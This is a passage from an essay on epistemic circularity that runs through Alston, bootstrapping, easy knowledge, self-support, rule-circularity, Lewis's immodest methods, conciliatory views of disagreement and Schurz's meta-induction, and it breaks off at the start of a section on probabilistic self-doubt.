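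Alston asks how anyone could show that the senses are reliable. By "reliable" he means that they give people mostly true beliefs in the situations people are usually in, so it doesn't matter that a clever demon could fool them. The obvious way is to examine their record:

1. At noon, Ann looked out of the window and believed that there was a goldfinch there, and there was.
2. At one o'clock, she believed that there was a car outside, and there was.
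3. She went on like this for a long time, and 97% of her beliefs were true.
4. So Ann's eyesight is reliable.

This argument is epistemically circular but not logically circular. None of its premises states that Ann's eyesight is reliable, but each includes a claim about what was really there, which she learned by looking.

Ann could check some things by touch, but then she would rely on another of her senses. If she set up a camera, somebody would have to look at the photographs. Even if ecology were advanced enough to let her calculate where every goldfinch must be, scientists would have based it on observations. She could argue that the senses must be reliable because they let people make successful predictions, but people have to look to see whether a prediction came true. Alston calls a source "basic" if every otherwise good argument for its reliability uses premises from that source.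 He finds it plausible that the senses, memory, introspection and reasoning are all basic, though he does not claim to have proved it.

He nevertheless thinks that Ann's argument can justify its conclusion:

1. If it looks to Ann as though there is a goldfinch, and she has no good reason to think otherwise, she is justified in believing that there is one.
2. For this, she does not first need to be justified in believing that her eyesight is reliable.
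3. So her premises can be justified before her conclusion is.
4. Her premises are good inductive evidence for her conclusion.
5. So she can become justified in believing the conclusion by inferring it from the premises.

Step 2 is the controversial one. Someone might object that how things look is not enough, and that Ann also needs a justified belief that her eyesight is reliable. Alston replies that we could then ask whether she must also be justified in thinking that this combination is reliable, and so on without end. At some point a condition has to be enough just because Ann meets it, and Alston sees no reason why the first condition should not be. This doesn't prove that how things look is enough, but his opponents have to explain why they would stop later.

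The argument cannot convince a person who distrusts her eyes in practice as well as in theory, because she would reject its premises. But Alston thinks it can help someone who trusts her eyes all day and, when she thinks about it, cannot see why she should. She already accepts in practice that her eyesight is reliable, and the argument gives her a reason to accept it explicitly.

She may also try to show that she is justified in believing each premise. For the belief about the goldfinch, she has to appeal to the principle in step 1. According to Alston, that principle holds only if eyesight is reliable. So to justify the principle she has to rely on the conclusion she was trying to reach, which makes her reasoning logically circular after all. He concludes that people can show any one of their beliefs to be justified, but not all of them at once, because each justification relies on further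 beliefs.

### Roxanne's petrol gauge

In 2000 Jonathan Vogel described a case that makes Alston's view look much too generous. Roxanne's car has a reliable petrol gauge, but she has no evidence that it is reliable and no other way of finding out how much petrol she has. In the version that Barnett (2013) gives in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, she reads the gauge once a day for ten days. On the first day she reasons like this:

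1. The gauge reads "full".
2. So the tank is full.
3. So the gauge is right today.

On the second day the gauge reads "¼", and she concludes that it is right again. After ten days she has counted ten correct readings out of ten, and she infers that the gauge is reliable.

An unreliable gauge would also have scored ten out of ten. If the needle had been stuck at "½", Roxanne would have believed every day that the tank was half full, and counted another success. Most philosophers think this procedure, called bootstrapping, cannot give her knowledge that the gauge is reliable. Vogel used it against reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable source. Roxanne's gauge is in fact reliable, so reliabilism implies that her belief about the tank is justified every day. It is then hard to see why she may not conclude from her ten successes that the gauge is reliable.

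Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that this problem affects not only reliabilism but any theory that lets people learn things from a source before they know that the source is reliable. He called it the problem of easy knowledge, and it can arise without any track record. Suppose a woman looks at a wall and comes to know that it is red. It follows that the wall is not a white one with a red light shining on it, so she can apparently rule out trick lighting without checking the lamps, even though a white wall under a red light would have looked the same to her.

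We could require people to know that a source is reliable before they can learn anything from it. But they would have to learn that from some source, which they would first have to know to be reliable. Since people have a limited number of sources, they would eventually have to reason in a circle, which is one horn of the Münchhausen trilemma. A requirement meant to keep knowledge from being too easy therefore seems to make it impossible. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that nobody has a completely satisfactory solution.

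### Whether such support is worth anything

Richard Fumerton thinks that using a method to show its own reliability has no value. He finds it obvious that nobody can use perception to justify trusting perception, or induction to justify trusting induction, and he rejects any theory of justification that allows either.

Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, gives a reason for this intuition. He thinks that if an investigation cannot undermine a conclusion, it cannot support it either. He calls an investigation "no-lose" if it meets three conditions:

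- At the start, the investigator is not justified in believing the conclusion.
- She knows that she will not end up justified in rejecting it.
- She knows that if it is true, she will end up justified in believing it.

For example, a king has heard an unreliable rumour that a visiting jester is a ladies' man. To settle the matter, he orders the jester to describe his conquests. If the rumour is true, the jester must tell true stories, and if it is false, he must invent convincing ones. The jester talks all evening, and every story happens to be true. It would be absurd if the king were now justified in believing the rumour, since he knew beforehand that he would hear such stories either way. Roxanne is in the same position if she knows how she is going to reason.

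Vogel had considered a similar diagnosis but doubted it, because a woman surely knows that she is conscious, even though the process by which she knows it could never produce the answer "no". Titelbaum answers that she could never have investigated the question without already being justified in believing that she was conscious. Her case therefore does not meet the first condition.

Barnett thinks that Roxanne goes wrong earlier, when she believes the readings. Suppose the gauge has five possible readings. A gauge that showed one of them at random each day would be right ten days in a row only about once in ten million times. So if Roxanne were justified in believing that her gauge had been right every day, she would have overwhelming evidence that it was not random. She has no such evidence, so she cannot have been justified in believing the readings. On this view, there is nothing especially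 bad about using a source to assess itself, and Roxanne should not have trusted an unverified gauge even about petrol.

This seems right about gauges. But if it also applied to eyesight and memory, nobody would be justified in believing anything. Barnett suggests that it does not, because people may trust their own faculties, unlike outside sources such as gauges and witnesses, without first having evidence that they are reliable. Crispin Wright also holds that people are entitled to trust their basic sources without evidence, partly because they could not inquire into anything otherwise. A sceptic can agree that it is practical for people to trust their eyes and still ask whether their eyes are trustworthy. Alston offered a similar practical defence in 1993 but had given it up by 2005. Lammenranta criticises that defence in *Circularity and Stability*.

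In 2004, Michael Bergmann distinguished harmful from harmless circularity by asking whether the believer already doubted the source. Suppose a man believes that his colour vision is unreliable, or has thought about it and suspended judgement. This undermines all his beliefs about colours, so he cannot use them to remove the doubt. If he never had such a doubt, Bergmann sees no harm in his learning from his eyes that his eyes are reliable. His case is strong for basic sources, because everyone has to trust some source they have not checked independently.

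The usual objection is that Roxanne has no doubts either, only ignorance, and her procedure still seems worthless. Perhaps Bergmann could reply that someone who sets out to learn whether her gauge is reliable has considered the question without making up her mind, and so has a doubt of the second kind. But then circular support would be harmless mainly for people who never asked the question.

Ernest Sosa distinguished "animal knowledge", which requires only a true belief from a reliable source, from "reflective knowledge", which also requires a coherent view of one's own faculties that includes their reliability. The distinction is attractive because someone who understands how eyes work, and why they do worse in fog, seems better off than someone who just has good eyes. Cohen and James Van Cleve objected that Roxanne can get reflective knowledge just as easily as before. She goes through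 the same steps and ends up with beliefs about the petrol, the readings and the gauge that all fit together.

Roxanne's beliefs about her gauge fit together, but they contain very little information. *Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?* argues that the amount of material matters. Believing a witness simply because he says he is reliable is dogmatic. But if he has given a long and detailed account, a listener can use the account itself to judge him, as long as she does so critically, for example by checking whether he contradicts himself.

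### When using a method could expose its faults

Keith DeRose made a similar point in 1992 in reply to Reid's remark about asking a man whether he is honest. Defending Descartes's use of reason to vindicate reason, DeRose argued that people can discover that a faculty is unreliable by using it, so finding it reliable by using it may be worth something (quoted in Barnett). Alston, too, came to distinguish trivial self-support, which any source can get from its own track record, from "significant self-support", which a source has only when using it could have exposed its faults.

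Eyesight earns some support of this kind. People found the blind spot by looking, and they can see that a straight stick appears bent in water. Even a petrol gauge can expose its own faults to some extent. If the reading rises from "¼" to "full" overnight in a locked garage, Roxanne has good reason to distrust it. (To exclude clues like this, Titelbaum has her brother drive the car or add petrol every day before she looks.)

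The strength of this support depends on how the source might have gone wrong. Alvin Goldman observed that if eyesight made mistakes at random, people would constantly find their visual beliefs contradicting one another. These beliefs mostly agree, which is good evidence against random error. But if eyesight misled people systematically, for example by making everything look slightly closer than it was, their visual beliefs might agree perfectly. So a method's results can provide evidence against faults that would have shown up in them, but other faults remain possible.

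### Whether self-application can only count against a method

There is a good argument that applying a method to itself can count against the method. Suppose an astrologer consults the stars about astrology, and her charts imply that astrology is worthless. Someone might still think that self-application can only count against a method, never in its favour.

1. Suppose that astrology is completely reliable.
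2. Then her charts are right, and astrology is worthless.
3. This contradicts step 1, so astrology is not completely reliable.

Nobody has to trust the charts to accept this argument. If the charts had implied that astrology is reliable, the corresponding argument would only have shown that if astrology is reliable, then it is reliable.

This shows that self-refutation can amount to a proof when self-support does not, but evidence can be useful without being a proof. Barnett imagines an island where knights always answer correctly, knaves always answer incorrectly, and fools answer at random. A visitor called Carol meets an islander who is equally likely to be a knight or a fool, and asks him whether he is a knight. A knight would certainly say yes, and a fool would say yes half the time. If he says yes, the probability that he is a knight is

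(1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + ½ × ½) = ⅔.

If he says no, he must be a fool.

So his own word must count in his favour, because a "no" would have counted against him. Before he answers, the probability of a "yes" is ¾ and that of a "no" is ¼. Carol's confidence after each answer, weighted by these probabilities, must average out to the ½ she started with: ¾ × ⅔ + ¼ × 0 = ½. If she is consistent and expects one answer to lower her confidence, she must expect the other to raise it.

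Both answers are evidence, but a "no" shows for certain that he is a fool, while a "yes" raises the probability that he is a knight only from ½ to ⅔. What he says about himself is also weaker evidence than what he says about others. If he told Carol that another islander, also equally likely to be a knight or a fool, was a knight, the probability of that would be ¾. This is because a fool who is wrong about someone else may overrate or underrate them, but a fool who is wrong about himself always overrates himself.

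If there are knaves on the island, the results are different, because a knave also claims to be a knight. In each row of this table, Carol initially considers all possibilities equally likely.

| What he might be | Probability that he is a knight, before he answers | After "yes" | After "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight or fool | ½ | ⅔ | 0 |
| Knight or knave | ½ | ½ | Nobody would say no |
| Knight, fool or knave | ⅓ | ⅖ | 0 |

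In the second row, asking him is as useless as asking the crystal ball. In the third row, a "yes" raises the probability that he is a knight and the probability that he is a knave by the same amount. If Carol then asks him whether it will rain, the probability that he is right is still ½. Barnett uses this result against DeRose. Descartes worried that a demon had designed his reason to mislead him, and someone who used such a faculty to check itself would also conclude that it was reliable.

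Real methods are rarely as reliable as knights. Suppose that the islander is equally likely to be a fool or a fairly reliable person who answers correctly nine times in ten. If Carol asks him whether he is fairly reliable, a "yes" raises the probability that he is from 50% to about 64%, and a "no" lowers it to about 17%. The probability stays above zero because a fairly reliable person could say "no" by mistake. So we can keep trusting a mostly reliable method despite some evidence against it, as people kept trusting eyesight after they discovered the blind spot.

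### Rules of inference

Circularity is harder to avoid with rules of inference, because every argument uses some. Lewis Carroll showed this in an 1895 dialogue between Achilles and a tortoise. The tortoise accepts the premises of a valid argument but not its conclusion. Achilles asks it to accept a further premise, that if those premises are true, so is the conclusion. The tortoise accepts this too but still doesn't draw the conclusion, so Achilles needs another premise, and then another. However many premises the tortoise accepts, it can't reach the conclusion without making an inference. People therefore have to use some rules before they can justify any. An argument for a rule is rule-circular if it uses that same rule.

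Take modus ponens, the rule that lets us infer B from "if A, then B" and A. Here is an argument that it never leads from truth to falsehood:

1. Suppose that "if A, then B" is true and that A is true.
2. If "if A, then B" and A are both true, then B is true.
3. So B is true.

The last step uses modus ponens. In 1976 Susan Haack showed that an equally circular argument supports an invalid rule, which lets us infer A from "if A, then B" and B. (This is the fallacious rule that Miller tested with the Amazon.)

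1. Suppose that "if A, then B" is true and that B is true.
2. Since "if A, then B" is true, if A is true, then B is true.
3. B is true.
4. So A is true.

The last step applies the invalid rule to steps 2 and 3. Someone who reasons by that rule will find nothing wrong with it. We can say that the first argument is better because modus ponens is valid, but the argument was supposed to show that modus ponens is valid. Perhaps it can still help people who already reason well understand why modus ponens works. But people who reason badly could find the second argument just as illuminating. Barnett leaves open whether rule-circular arguments are always defective, although he is sure that Roxanne's is.

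The asymmetry is much clearer here than in the island example. Miller's rule that any statement follows from any other supports itself, because "this rule is valid" follows from any premise. As Miller showed, the rule also lets us construct a counterexample to it. It would be odd to give these two results equal weight, because we could derive "this rule is valid" however bad the rule was, whereas a valid rule cannot lead from true premises to the conclusion that it is invalid.

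### Fallible reasons for fallibilism

Alexander's undecided person wonders whether inconclusive reasons can ever justify a belief, and the reasons for fallibilism are inconclusive. Her problem is closer to rule-circularity than to Roxanne's mistake. She can argue from illusions and lapses of memory without using the premise that inconclusive reasons can justify beliefs, but she has to treat such reasons as good enough when she draws her conclusion.

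Alston's distinction between being justified and convincing a doubter fits Alexander's answer. If inconclusive reasons do justify beliefs, they can justify a belief in fallibilism, even for someone who has not first proved that they can. Alexander grants that there can be good reasons of this kind, but they cannot persuade someone who gives inconclusive reasons no weight. Few people would be like this, because they would never have a reason to trust even a bus timetable. Someone who is undecided only in theory already relies on inconclusive reasons every day, and Alston thought that a circular argument could help such a person.

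The fallibilist has learned only that if she is right, her reasons may be good ones, which doesn't show that fallibilism is true. Her opponent holds that only conclusive reasons justify a belief, so he needs a conclusive reason for that view. He might say that it is self-evident, but Frege could have said the same about his axiom. If the opponent has no conclusive reason, his view implies that he isn't justified in believing it, so self-application counts more against his view than it counts for fallibilism.

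Kyriacou (2023), in *How Not to Be a Fallibilist*, accuses fallibilists of a different kind of circularity. The usual argument for fallibilism about knowledge is that people know a great many things, but their evidence seldom rules out error, so knowledge cannot require evidence that does. Kyriacou thinks that the first premise depends on mental shortcuts and has no independent justification, and that reasoning from it begs the question and amounts to bootstrapping. An infallibilist would dispute that people know so much. But the charge does not affect Peirce's claim that any belief could be wrong, because a person can collect examples of mistakes without assuming that anyone's ordinary beliefs count as knowledge.

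Leite argues that a fallibilist can know that she knows something, even though a case in which she knows it may feel exactly like one in which she doesn't. She needs to apply her theory consistently at both levels: she knows some things on inconclusive grounds, so she can also know on inconclusive grounds that she knows them. Similarly, she can judge her reasons for fallibilism to be good without proving that they are.

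Someone who uses inconclusive evidence to judge whether such evidence is reliable could find that it is not. Fallibilists like Peirce hold that any belief could be wrong but that inconclusive evidence can still be good evidence. Every mistake discovered supports the first claim, but too many mistakes would threaten the second. Suppose a historian found that nine out of ten conclusions people had drawn from apparently good but inconclusive evidence were later overturned. She would then have inconclusive evidence that people should not rely on inconclusive evidence, and would have to decide how far to trust her own finding.

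## Methods that recommend themselves and methods that do not

A historian who finds that apparently good evidence usually misleads people still has to form opinions about the past. She needs to know whether another method would work better. That is easier to answer than whether her method is reliable, because the best available method need not be very good. But she has to use some method to compare methods, and the answer may depend on which one she uses.

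### Magazines that rate magazines

David Lewis discussed this problem in *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971). He defined an inductive method as a systematic way of letting evidence determine a person's credences, which are degrees of belief expressed as numbers from 0 to 1. Someone with a credence of 0.7 in rain is 70% confident that it will rain. A person can use such a method to estimate unknown quantities, such as the speed of a racehorse or the accuracy of an inductive method.

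Lewis compared her to a shopper in a country where consumer magazines rate one another as well as toasters and cars. To look up which magazine is best, the shopper first has to know which one to consult.

A method is immodest if, by its own estimate, it is at least as accurate as every rival. Lewis argued that nobody can go on trusting a method that lacks this property:

1. A woman trusts method M and wants her estimates to be as accurate as possible.
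2. By M's estimate, a rival method N is more accurate than M.
3. Since she trusts M, she accepts this estimate.
4. So she should switch to N.
5. If N is not immodest either, she should switch again, and so on until she reaches a method that is.

Step 2 requires a particular rival method. A chess player can be sure that there are better ways of choosing moves than hers, but if she has no idea what they are, she can't switch to them. So someone can use an immodest method and still be modest in the ordinary sense of believing that better methods exist.

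Lewis thought immodesty was necessary but not sufficient for stable trust. "Immodesty is too easy to come by", he wrote, after describing a fortune-teller who uses a crystal ball to confirm that crystal gazing works.

### Why nearly everyone passes

Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between a credence and the truth, so lower scores are better. For a forecast of rain, the truth counts as 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't.

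Take a woman whose credence in rain is 0.7. If she reports 0.7, she will score 0.3² = 0.09 if it rains and 0.7² = 0.49 if it stays dry. Her expected score is

0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21.

If she reported 0.9 instead, the two possible scores would be 0.01 and 0.81, and she would expect

0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25.

So she expects to do better with her own credence. In general, someone with credence p who reports r expects a score of

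p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)².

The first term on the right is the same whatever she reports, and the second is zero only if she reports p. Her brother, whose credence is 0.9, therefore also prefers to report his own credence. He expects a penalty of 0.09 from reporting 0.9 and 0.13 from reporting 0.7.

A score is strictly proper if everyone with coherent credences (credences that obey the laws of probability) expects their own credences to score better than any others. The Brier score is one of many. Under any strictly proper score, a man who is 99% confident that the moon is made of cheese approves of his own credence just as a geologist approves of hers. So self-approval shows only that a person's credences are coherent.

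Under other scores, a person can expect a lower penalty from reporting a credence she doesn't hold. If the penalty were the plain difference between credence and truth, the woman would expect a penalty of 0.42 from reporting her actual credence of 0.7, but only 0.3 from reporting 1. By that measure, she should become certain of rain merely because she thinks it likely. It seems more sensible to fault the measure than her credence.

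Lewis had to make a similar choice. He applied his test to a family of methods that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap had described, which differ in how cautiously they learn from a sample. Suppose somebody draws ten balls from an urn of red and black balls, and gets eight red and two black. A user of one of these methods adds λ imaginary balls to the sample, half of each colour, and takes the proportion of red in the enlarged sample as her credence that the next ball will be red. Her credence is 8/10 if λ = 0 and 13/20 if λ = 10.

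Lewis used a measure of accuracy from Carnap to prove that exactly one value of λ gives an immodest method on any given sample. This seemed to offer a way to choose the right degree of caution, but if all the balls drawn so far are one colour, the value is 0, so someone who has seen a single red ball must be certain that the next will be red. Lewis considered this plainly unreasonable, but he kept the requirement of immodesty and preferred to look for a different measure of accuracy.

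Spielman (1972), in *Lewis on Immodest Inductive Models*, argued that Lewis had set up his equations wrongly. Lewis's reply, *Spielman and Lewis on Inductive Immodesty* (1974), describes the correction, which is that an estimate of a method's accuracy should ignore how the method would do in circumstances the evidence has already ruled out. With this change, all of Carnap's methods are immodest on any evidence. Spielman concluded that the test has no value. It cannot help anyone choose among Carnap's methods, but it could still exclude a method from outside the family if that method fails the test.

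A forecaster takes more of a risk if she compares her expected score with her actual one. If the woman and her brother report the same credences every day for a year, and it rains on half the days, she will average 0.29 instead of the 0.21 she expected, and he will average 0.41 instead of 0.09. Both fail the test, he by much more. But a forecaster who always reports 0.5 expects a score of 0.25 and gets exactly that whatever the weather, so she passes without knowing anything about rain. To reveal her ignorance, we have to compare her actual score with those of her rivals.

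### A rule that counts against itself

Some sensible rules seem to fail Lewis's test. When two equally good doctors examine the same X-ray and disagree, at least one has made a mistake, and neither has any special reason to think it was the other. It seems that both should become less confident. According to conciliatory views, people should respond this way to disagreement on any subject, including whether conciliatory views are right.

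In *Epistemic Modesty Defended*, Christensen (2013) describes Connie, who has thought hard about disagreement and has a credence of 0.99 in the conciliatory rule. She meets Steadman, whom she considers her equal as a philosopher. He is just as confident of the steadfast view, that people may keep their opinions when their equals disagree. They argue all day and neither persuades the other. Connie then follows her rule and splits the difference between her 0.99 and his 0.01, which lowers her credence in the rule to 0.5.

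If they met again the next day, she would not need to split the difference again, which would take her down to about 0.25, or keep doing so until she agreed with him completely. In *How to disagree about how to disagree* (2007), Adam Elga explains that once she knows Steadman is stubborn, his second refusal to move gives her no new information.

A different difficulty arises even if they never meet again. Connie now gives each rule a credence of 0.5. By the conciliatory rule, her credence in that rule should be 0.5, and by the steadfast one it should have stayed at 0.99. If she compromises between them, she arrives at about 0.75. But then she thinks the conciliatory rule more likely to be right, so she should give its verdict more weight, which brings her down to about 0.62. The philosopher Matt Weiner pointed out that there is a stable answer. Connie's credence x has to satisfy

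x = 0.5x + 0.99(1 − x),

so x is about 0.66.

The arithmetic of this solution works, but Christensen finds something odd about it. The more likely Connie thinks the conciliatory rule is, the more she has to lower her credence in it, and the more likely she thinks its rival is, the more she has to raise that credence. He suspects the fault lies in the plausible idea of averaging the verdicts of rival rules.

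### Elga's exemption

Elga thinks that the conciliatory rule is worse than unstable. His paper later appeared in Feldman and Warfield's collection *Disagreement* (2010), and its main argument adapts Lewis's magazines. Suppose that *Consumer Reports* advises readers to buy only toaster X and also to follow *Smart Shopper*, which advises them to buy only toaster Y. Nobody can take all this advice. The same goes for methods of forming beliefs:

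1. Someone who follows method M should switch to method N after seeing lightning.
2. M and N require different beliefs after lightning followed by a rainbow.
3. So if she sees lightning and then a rainbow, M directly requires one belief, and also requires her to follow N, which requires another.
4. She cannot have both, so M is incoherent.

Connie became less confident in her rule but did not give it up. Elga answers that even a partial loss of confidence should change how Connie responds to later disagreements, and that this is enough for the argument.

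An example from Christensen's later paper *Akratic (Epistemic) Modesty* shows how. Alma has a credence of 0.9 in physicalism, the view that everything about the mind is physical. Then Bento, a philosopher as good as she is, rejects it, and she lowers her credence to 0.5. When he rejects the conciliatory rule too, she lowers her credence in the rule to 0.5. She now thinks it equally likely that her credence in physicalism should be 0.5 and that it should have stayed at 0.9. If her credence in physicalism should reflect this uncertainty, it should be around 0.7, but the conciliatory rule permits only 0.5.

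Elga concludes that no rule that applies to everything can be conciliatory. Any fundamental rule, one whose use no other rule governs, "must be dogmatic with respect to its own correctness". He recommends conciliation about every subject except disagreement itself.

Elga admits that this looks like special pleading. He replies with a story in which *Consumer Reports* has rated itself the best consumer magazine for twenty-eight years, and a reader complains that the editors have exempted themselves from their usual standards. The editors answer that they cannot consistently recommend a toaster while recommending a magazine that advises against it. Every magazine that gives advice is in the same position, so the editors have not made an arbitrary exception for their own.

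This is a good defence of the editors' consistency, but it also means that readers should ignore the rating, because the editors of the worst magazine would have had to print the same thing. Similarly, someone who never changes her mind, whoever disagrees with her, will never have to give up that policy because of a disagreement. Her policy satisfies Elga's requirement without a special exemption, but it is still a bad policy.

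Blessenohl (2015) raises a different objection in *Self-Exempting Conciliationism is Arbitrary*. The usual reason for conciliation is that an equal's disagreement is evidence of a mistake, and that reason applies just as well to disagreements about disagreement. So Elga would have to support most of his rule with an argument that implies there should be no exemption, and support the exemption with another. Even if the second argument is sound, he still has to explain what is wrong with the first.

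Blessenohl reports that John Pittard tried to find a single reason for both parts of the rule. Suppose Alice is conciliatory because she wants to defer to her equals, and Bob rejects the conciliatory rule. If she lowers her credence in the rule, she defers to his opinion but relies on reasoning he rejects. If she doesn't, she avoids that reasoning but ignores his opinion. Since she cannot defer to him in both ways, deference gives her no reason to lower her credence.

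Blessenohl answers that people have reason to defer because disagreement is evidence, and that this gives no support for treating the two kinds of deference as equally important. He adds that Pittard's argument works only if Bob rejects the rule outright. If Bob has some doubts about it, Alice should still become a little less confident, and Elga's problem returns.

### Whether a correct rule can advise doubt about itself

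Christensen objects to the exemption because it would require him to be certain of a difficult philosophical theory. He would have reached the theory by the same sort of thinking that often leads him astray on other topics. He has no reason to think himself especially reliable about this one, and if he is just lucky, he can't see how he could know it.

He also thinks that Elga's argument would prove too much. Suppose that somebody has thought about a complex question for ten minutes, and then learns that many people, most of them cleverer than she is, have thought about it for a long time and independently reached the opposite answer. Surely she should become less confident. But if her question was whether people should ever respond to disagreement in this way, the principle that they should would count against itself, and Elga's argument would refute it. The argument would also refute the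 principle that a doctor should doubt her diagnosis when she learns that she is exhausted and affected by a drug that distorts judgement.

The contradiction depends on an unstated premise, that Alma's credence in physicalism must fit her opinions about which credences are rational. Without that premise, as Christensen points out, she can obey the conciliatory rule perfectly by keeping her credences in physicalism and in the rule both at 0.5. Littlejohn's *Should we be dogmatically conciliatory?* (2019) makes the same point with a comparison from the jurist John Austin. A utilitarian does not expect lovers to think about the general good when they kiss, and the lovers can promote the general good without having any opinion about utilitarianism.

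That premise is hard to give up, because it would be strange for Alma to say that she is 50% confident but probably shouldn't be. In the 2013 paper, Christensen keeps it as an ideal. He thinks people should take evidence of their own mistakes seriously, and that their beliefs should fit their views about what is rational to believe. Usually they can do both, but when they get good evidence against a correct rule, they may have to fall short of one of these ideals. The rule can still be right, just as two duties can both be genuine even though they sometimes conflict.

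The main drawback is that anyone whose theory gives contradictory advice could claim to have discovered two conflicting ideals. Christensen answers that the conflicts occur only when people assess their own thinking. This limits the use of that defence somewhat, but we wanted to tell good theories from bad ones in those same cases.

*Akratic (Epistemic) Modesty* goes further and denies that the second ideal is a basic requirement. Suppose Chen has taken a drug that makes people get nine out of ten logic problems wrong, although they feel clear-headed. An argument looks invalid to her, so she concludes that it is probably valid. But if it is valid, a perfect reasoner with her evidence would have seen that it was, allowed for the drug, and concluded that it was probably invalid. So Chen thinks that perfect reasoning would probably not have produced her belief, but it would be odd for her to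 abandon it, since she also thinks it is probably true.

Alma has no drug to explain why the rational credence might be the less accurate one, but her own estimate of accuracy doesn't favour moving either. With a credence of 0.5 in physicalism, she expects a Brier score of 0.25 if she stays there and 0.41 if she returns to 0.9. She therefore passes Lewis's test but fails Elga's. Littlejohn also distinguishes the two tests, because someone can lose confidence in the conciliatory rule without estimating that a rival is more accurate. Lewis's argument for switching therefore doesn't apply to Alma, whatever we think of Elga's.

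### How firmly to hold fallibilism

A fallibilist who says "I may be wrong about fallibilism" might seem to be in Connie's position. The obvious way to state fallibilism as a rule about credences is that nobody should have a credence of 1 in anything. Someone who was certain of fallibilism would then have to become less confident of it, but any credence below 1 would satisfy the rule, whether 0.999 or 0.6.

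Suppose her credence is 0.95. The remaining 0.05 already accounts for the possibility that she is wrong. If she reduced her credence by another 5% because she might be wrong, she would be counting the same doubt twice. Thirteen such reductions would bring it below a half, although she had learned nothing new. She might worry that 0.95 is a bad estimate, but it could be too low as well as too high. If she thinks 0.93 and 0.97 are equally likely to be the right credence, the average is still 0.95.

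She should move when she learns something that would be more likely if fallibilism were false. Perhaps a colleague finds a mistake in her favourite argument for it. If she thinks that there was an 80% chance of this happening if fallibilism is false, and a 40% chance if it is true, her new credence should be

(0.95 × 0.4) / (0.95 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 0.8) ≈ 0.90.

Disagreement from able philosophers may also be evidence of this kind, but fallibilism does not settle how strong that evidence is. A fallibilist can agree with Steadman that other people's opinions should not change her views, as long as she admits she could be wrong about that.

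Elga's argument also does much less damage to her rule than to Alma's. Suppose that she has a credence of 0.9999 that 7 + 5 = 12, and gives a credence of 0.05 to a rival theory by which she should be certain of it. If she averages the two verdicts, she gets

0.95 × 0.9999 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.999905,

which is still less than 1. However small her credence in fallibilism becomes, the average stays below 1 unless that credence reaches zero. So she can doubt her rule, allow for that doubt in her other beliefs, and still obey the rule. Alma could not do this, because her rule demanded one exact number.

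A critic could answer that "never be certain" is only a small part of anyone's method, and that a complete method would give exact numbers for everything. Elga's requirement would then apply, and the fallibilist would have to be certain that her complete method is correct. She has to reject that conclusion, and Christensen supports her. He imagines a philosopher who has correctly formulated a single enormous rule that gives the best response to every possible situation. Other able philosophers would almost certainly dispute the rule, so the best response to the philosopher's situation would probably include some doubt about it. The rule itself would then require that doubt.

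Lewis's requirement suits the fallibilist much better than Elga's does. She can prefer her method to every known rival without being certain of it, or even thinking it especially good. The woman who reports 0.7, for example, expects a penalty of 0.21 but has no reason to report anything else.

### A guarantee instead of an estimate

The philosopher Gerhard Schurz compares methods without relying on any method's estimate of itself. He accepts Hume's argument that nobody can show without circularity that induction, the practice of projecting past regularities into the future, is reliable. According to a 2024 UC Irvine talk announcement, *The Optimality of Meta-Induction*, he claims instead that a certain way of applying induction to *methods* is optimal in every possible world, compared with all the methods a person has access to. Sterkenburg's *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*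 says this refines Hans Reichenbach's practical defence of induction, using machine-learning results on how to combine experts' predictions.

The simplest version is to copy whichever forecaster has the best record so far, but this can fail badly. Suppose a woman chooses between two forecasters this way, copying the first whenever they are tied. On odd days the first is wrong and the second is right, and on even days the reverse is true. She copies the first on day one and is wrong. The second is now ahead, so she copies him on day two and is wrong again. The two are then tied, and the cycle repeats. She is wrong every day, even though each forecaster is right half the time.

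In the version Schurz recommends, she averages the forecasts, weighting each forecaster in proportion to his lead, which is the amount by which her total penalty so far exceeds his. Those who have done no better than she has get no weight, and if nobody is ahead of her, she can forecast what she likes. For example, if one forecaster leads her by 6 points and gives rain 80%, and another leads her by 2 and gives it 40%, she says ¾ × 80% + ¼ × 40% = 70%.

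If there are m forecasters and daily penalties lie between 0 and 1, then after n days her average penalty exceeds that of the best forecaster by at most √(m/n). With the Brier score as the penalty, the proof is short:

1. The Brier score of an average forecast is never worse than the average of the forecasts' scores.
2. So if we multiply each forecaster's gain on her that day by his lead, and add up the results, the total is zero or less. (A forecaster who is behind her counts as having a lead of zero.)
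3. If a forecaster with lead L gains d on her, the square of his lead grows by at most 2Ld + d².
4. When we add this up over all the forecasters, the 2Ld terms come to zero or less by step 2, and each d² is at most 1. So the sum of the squared leads grows by at most m a day.
5. After n days the sum is at most mn, so nobody's lead exceeds √(mn). Dividing by n gives √(m/n).

Suppose she has access to a computer model, a farmer's rules of thumb, a friend who always predicts yesterday's weather, and a crystal ball. After 100 days, she can be at most √(4/100) = 0.2 behind the best of them. After 10,000 days, or about 27 years, she can be at most 0.02 behind, so if the computer model has averaged 0.15, she has averaged no worse than 0.17. This holds even if a demon chooses the weather each day after hearing her forecast. The guarantee also distinguishes her method from others, because someone who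 merely copies the leader doesn't have it.

The proof assumes that she hears every forecast before making her own and has an accurate record of the scores, which means trusting observation and memory. She also relies on logic and arithmetic throughout. She must be able to give in-between answers, because someone who can say only "rain" or "no rain" cannot report an average, and step 1 does not help them. The number of forecasters must also be small compared with the number of days, since with 100 forecasters after 100 days the bound is 1, which she could not exceed anyway.

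The guarantee is also only relative. If every forecaster she knows is hopeless, she may be nearly as hopeless. Schurz (2020), in *Meta-Induction*, accepts that in some worlds induction may be the "best of a bad lot". He thinks a relative guarantee is still enough to justify ordinary induction in a second step. Inductive methods have had the best record so far, so someone who weights methods by their records should now favour them.

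This second step helps her only to a limited extent, because the bound applies to her whole record and not to her next forecast. Suppose the crystal ball has done badly for years and is 100 points behind her, but from tomorrow it is always right. She will give it no weight until it has caught up, and she could lose up to a point a day to it for 100 days without breaking the bound. After that she would begin to follow it, and over a long enough period the loss would hardly affect her average. But the bound guarantees nothing about tomorrow's forecast, so it cannot help her if she has to stake everything on that one.

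## Whether a probability function can doubt itself

"Never be certain of anything" looked like an easy rule for a fallibilist, because she could doubt the rule and still obey it. But she cannot obey it at all if her credences must also obey the laws of probability:

1. No credence is below 0.
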